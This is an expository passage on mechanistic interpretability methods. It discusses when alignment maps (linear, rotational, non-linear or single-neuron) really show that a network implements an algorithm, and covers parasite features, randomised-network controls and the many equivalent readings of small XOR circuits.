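Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar findings about other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a common analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that they return apparently interpretable components even from transformers with random weights. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also trained a probe on an untrained BERT, and the probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

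Such a probe can be accurate because a random network passes on information about the words in a review, which the probe can use. Its accuracy doesn't show that the network computes the reviewer's opinion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of other effects.

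### Accepting that every algorithm fits

Geiger, Harding and Icard read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about rocks. The maps in the theorem satisfy causal and counterfactual conditions of the kind philosophers had hoped would block such arguments.

They are inclined to accept the conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some reversible map makes the two match, because the map gives real control: someone who has it can set L to "different", leave R unchanged, and get the answer the algorithm predicts. But they think such a claim can be true without explaining how the network behaves.

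One example is a circuit that computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. The circuit also has an idle gate that compares w with x and affects nothing. The idle gate's result and the final answer together determine whether y equals z, so a reversible map can recover both comparisons, and the circuit counts as implementing the natural algorithm. But overwriting the idle gate's value doesn't change the answer, so to imitate a change in L, an experimenter has to replace the function that produces the answer. If a child solved the task this way, we might not want to explain their success by saying they had noticed whether the second pair matched.

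They argue that a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. A child who really compares each pair and then compares the results should manage a new version of the task with arrows, if the child can tell up from down. People almost always want to know how a system will handle other inputs, or what it will do after further training, rather than just explain a fixed list of answers from one system at one time.

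This also affects how Geiger, Harding and Icard treat errors. Suppose a network matches the natural algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. A more complicated algorithm with that mistake built in would match perfectly. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the network's answer on that input as an error and tends to correct it. If the closer match were always the better explanation, it would be hard to say that the network had misrepresented anything.

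They add that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. This failure seems limited to the algorithm that copies w. Sutter and colleagues learned maps for the other two algorithms that scored almost perfectly, so the difficulty of learning a map does little to prevent mistaken attributions.

### Linear maps

Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. One good reason is that a linear map can do little computing of its own. For example, no weighted sum of the numbers describing two objects takes one value whenever the objects match and another whenever they don't. So if a rotation reveals a coordinate that represents whether the objects match, the network must have made the comparison. Later layers can also use linear coordinates easily, since every neuron begins by taking a weighted sum.

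Researchers dispute whether networks store their variables linearly. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do not. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case where anyone has found a pretrained large language model storing an algorithm's variable non-linearly, though some models arrange related concepts in shapes that need more than one dimension.

Linear maps can also create a connection that the network lacks, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose that one coordinate, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0 and singular if it is below. The subjects are all singular, so n is −1, and the network never uses g to set n. Now define

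a = g

b = n − g

For "the man", a is −1 and b is 0. If we swap in a = +1 from "the woman" and keep b at 0, n = a + b becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The map has combined two quantities that the network keeps separate, which makes the network appear to follow a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. If the map were a rotation, the same swap could raise n only as far as 0, the boundary between singular and plural.

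Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter assumptions, they prove a similar result for rotations. They also found the false rule about verbs in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

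Addition in Llama 3.1-8B is a more worrying case because the proposed algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 into the tens column. If Llama does the same, replacing its "carry" with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this change, but the more flexible map did. It combined two perpendicular directions, one that separates sums that carry from sums that don't and one that raises or lowers the answer by ten.

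Deleting both directions from that layer lowered accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The small drop suggests that Llama hardly needs the two directions for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The same kind of map could also link the carry to changes other than ten, which no sensible algorithm for addition would require. This check resembles a control task because it shows that the method also finds rules that nobody believes.

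### Single neurons

A stricter limit would allow the algorithm's variables to be matched only to neurons or groups of neurons, without mixing them. The network's arithmetic partly supports this choice, because a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. Neurons form a *privileged basis* if they are the natural coordinates for describing what a network stores.

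Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons because they often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Two publications from late 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reports that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

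If these findings hold widely, researchers would have a reason to prefer neurons regardless of which algorithm they hope to find. But the equality network is a counterexample among small networks, because its best match with groups of neurons was far from perfect. The argument from arithmetic is also weaker for the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its results, because no function like ReLU acts on those numbers one at a time. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found their parasite features in that running total.

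Knowing what each neuron does may also not be enough to identify a network's algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 subsets of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. On average, the neurons in each subset could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 readings in total. Exchanging 0 and 1 did not count as a new reading. They then used swaps to test two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their variables to neurons.

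When the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after about four gates.

Some of this freedom arises because an interpretation may leave out part of the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction, strictly applied, requires an account of every low-level state, and they think this requirement could help reduce that freedom. Locating a variable in the network requires a separate condition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention does not by itself show where the low-level model represents a given variable.

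Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can use whichever explanation is convenient. But 45,000 incompatible readings do not establish which algorithm the XOR network runs.

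### Simple maps and new inputs

Researchers can prefer simpler maps instead of banning some maps outright, much as Millhouse ranks interpretations of a physical system by their length. A simpler map can perform less of the computation itself. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Later in training, maps with one or two layers also matched perfectly. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The required complexity fell as the model learned, which is evidence that training built some of the structure that the complex map had been supplying.

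But there is no agreed way to decide how much extra complexity a better score is worth. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps because of the Pythia results, but say they cannot justify this preference formally.

Requiring a map to succeed on new inputs does not limit its form. The requirement is justified because people want explanations to apply beyond the cases they have already examined. It would rule out the maps that failed when the names changed. But repeating the swaps on new inputs is not enough, because parasite features can pass that test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues measured theirs on prompts outside the training data.

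A better test is whether the algorithm predicts what the network does when nobody interferes with it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A connection that exists only in the alignment map can't help with such predictions, because the network doesn't use it in ordinary runs.
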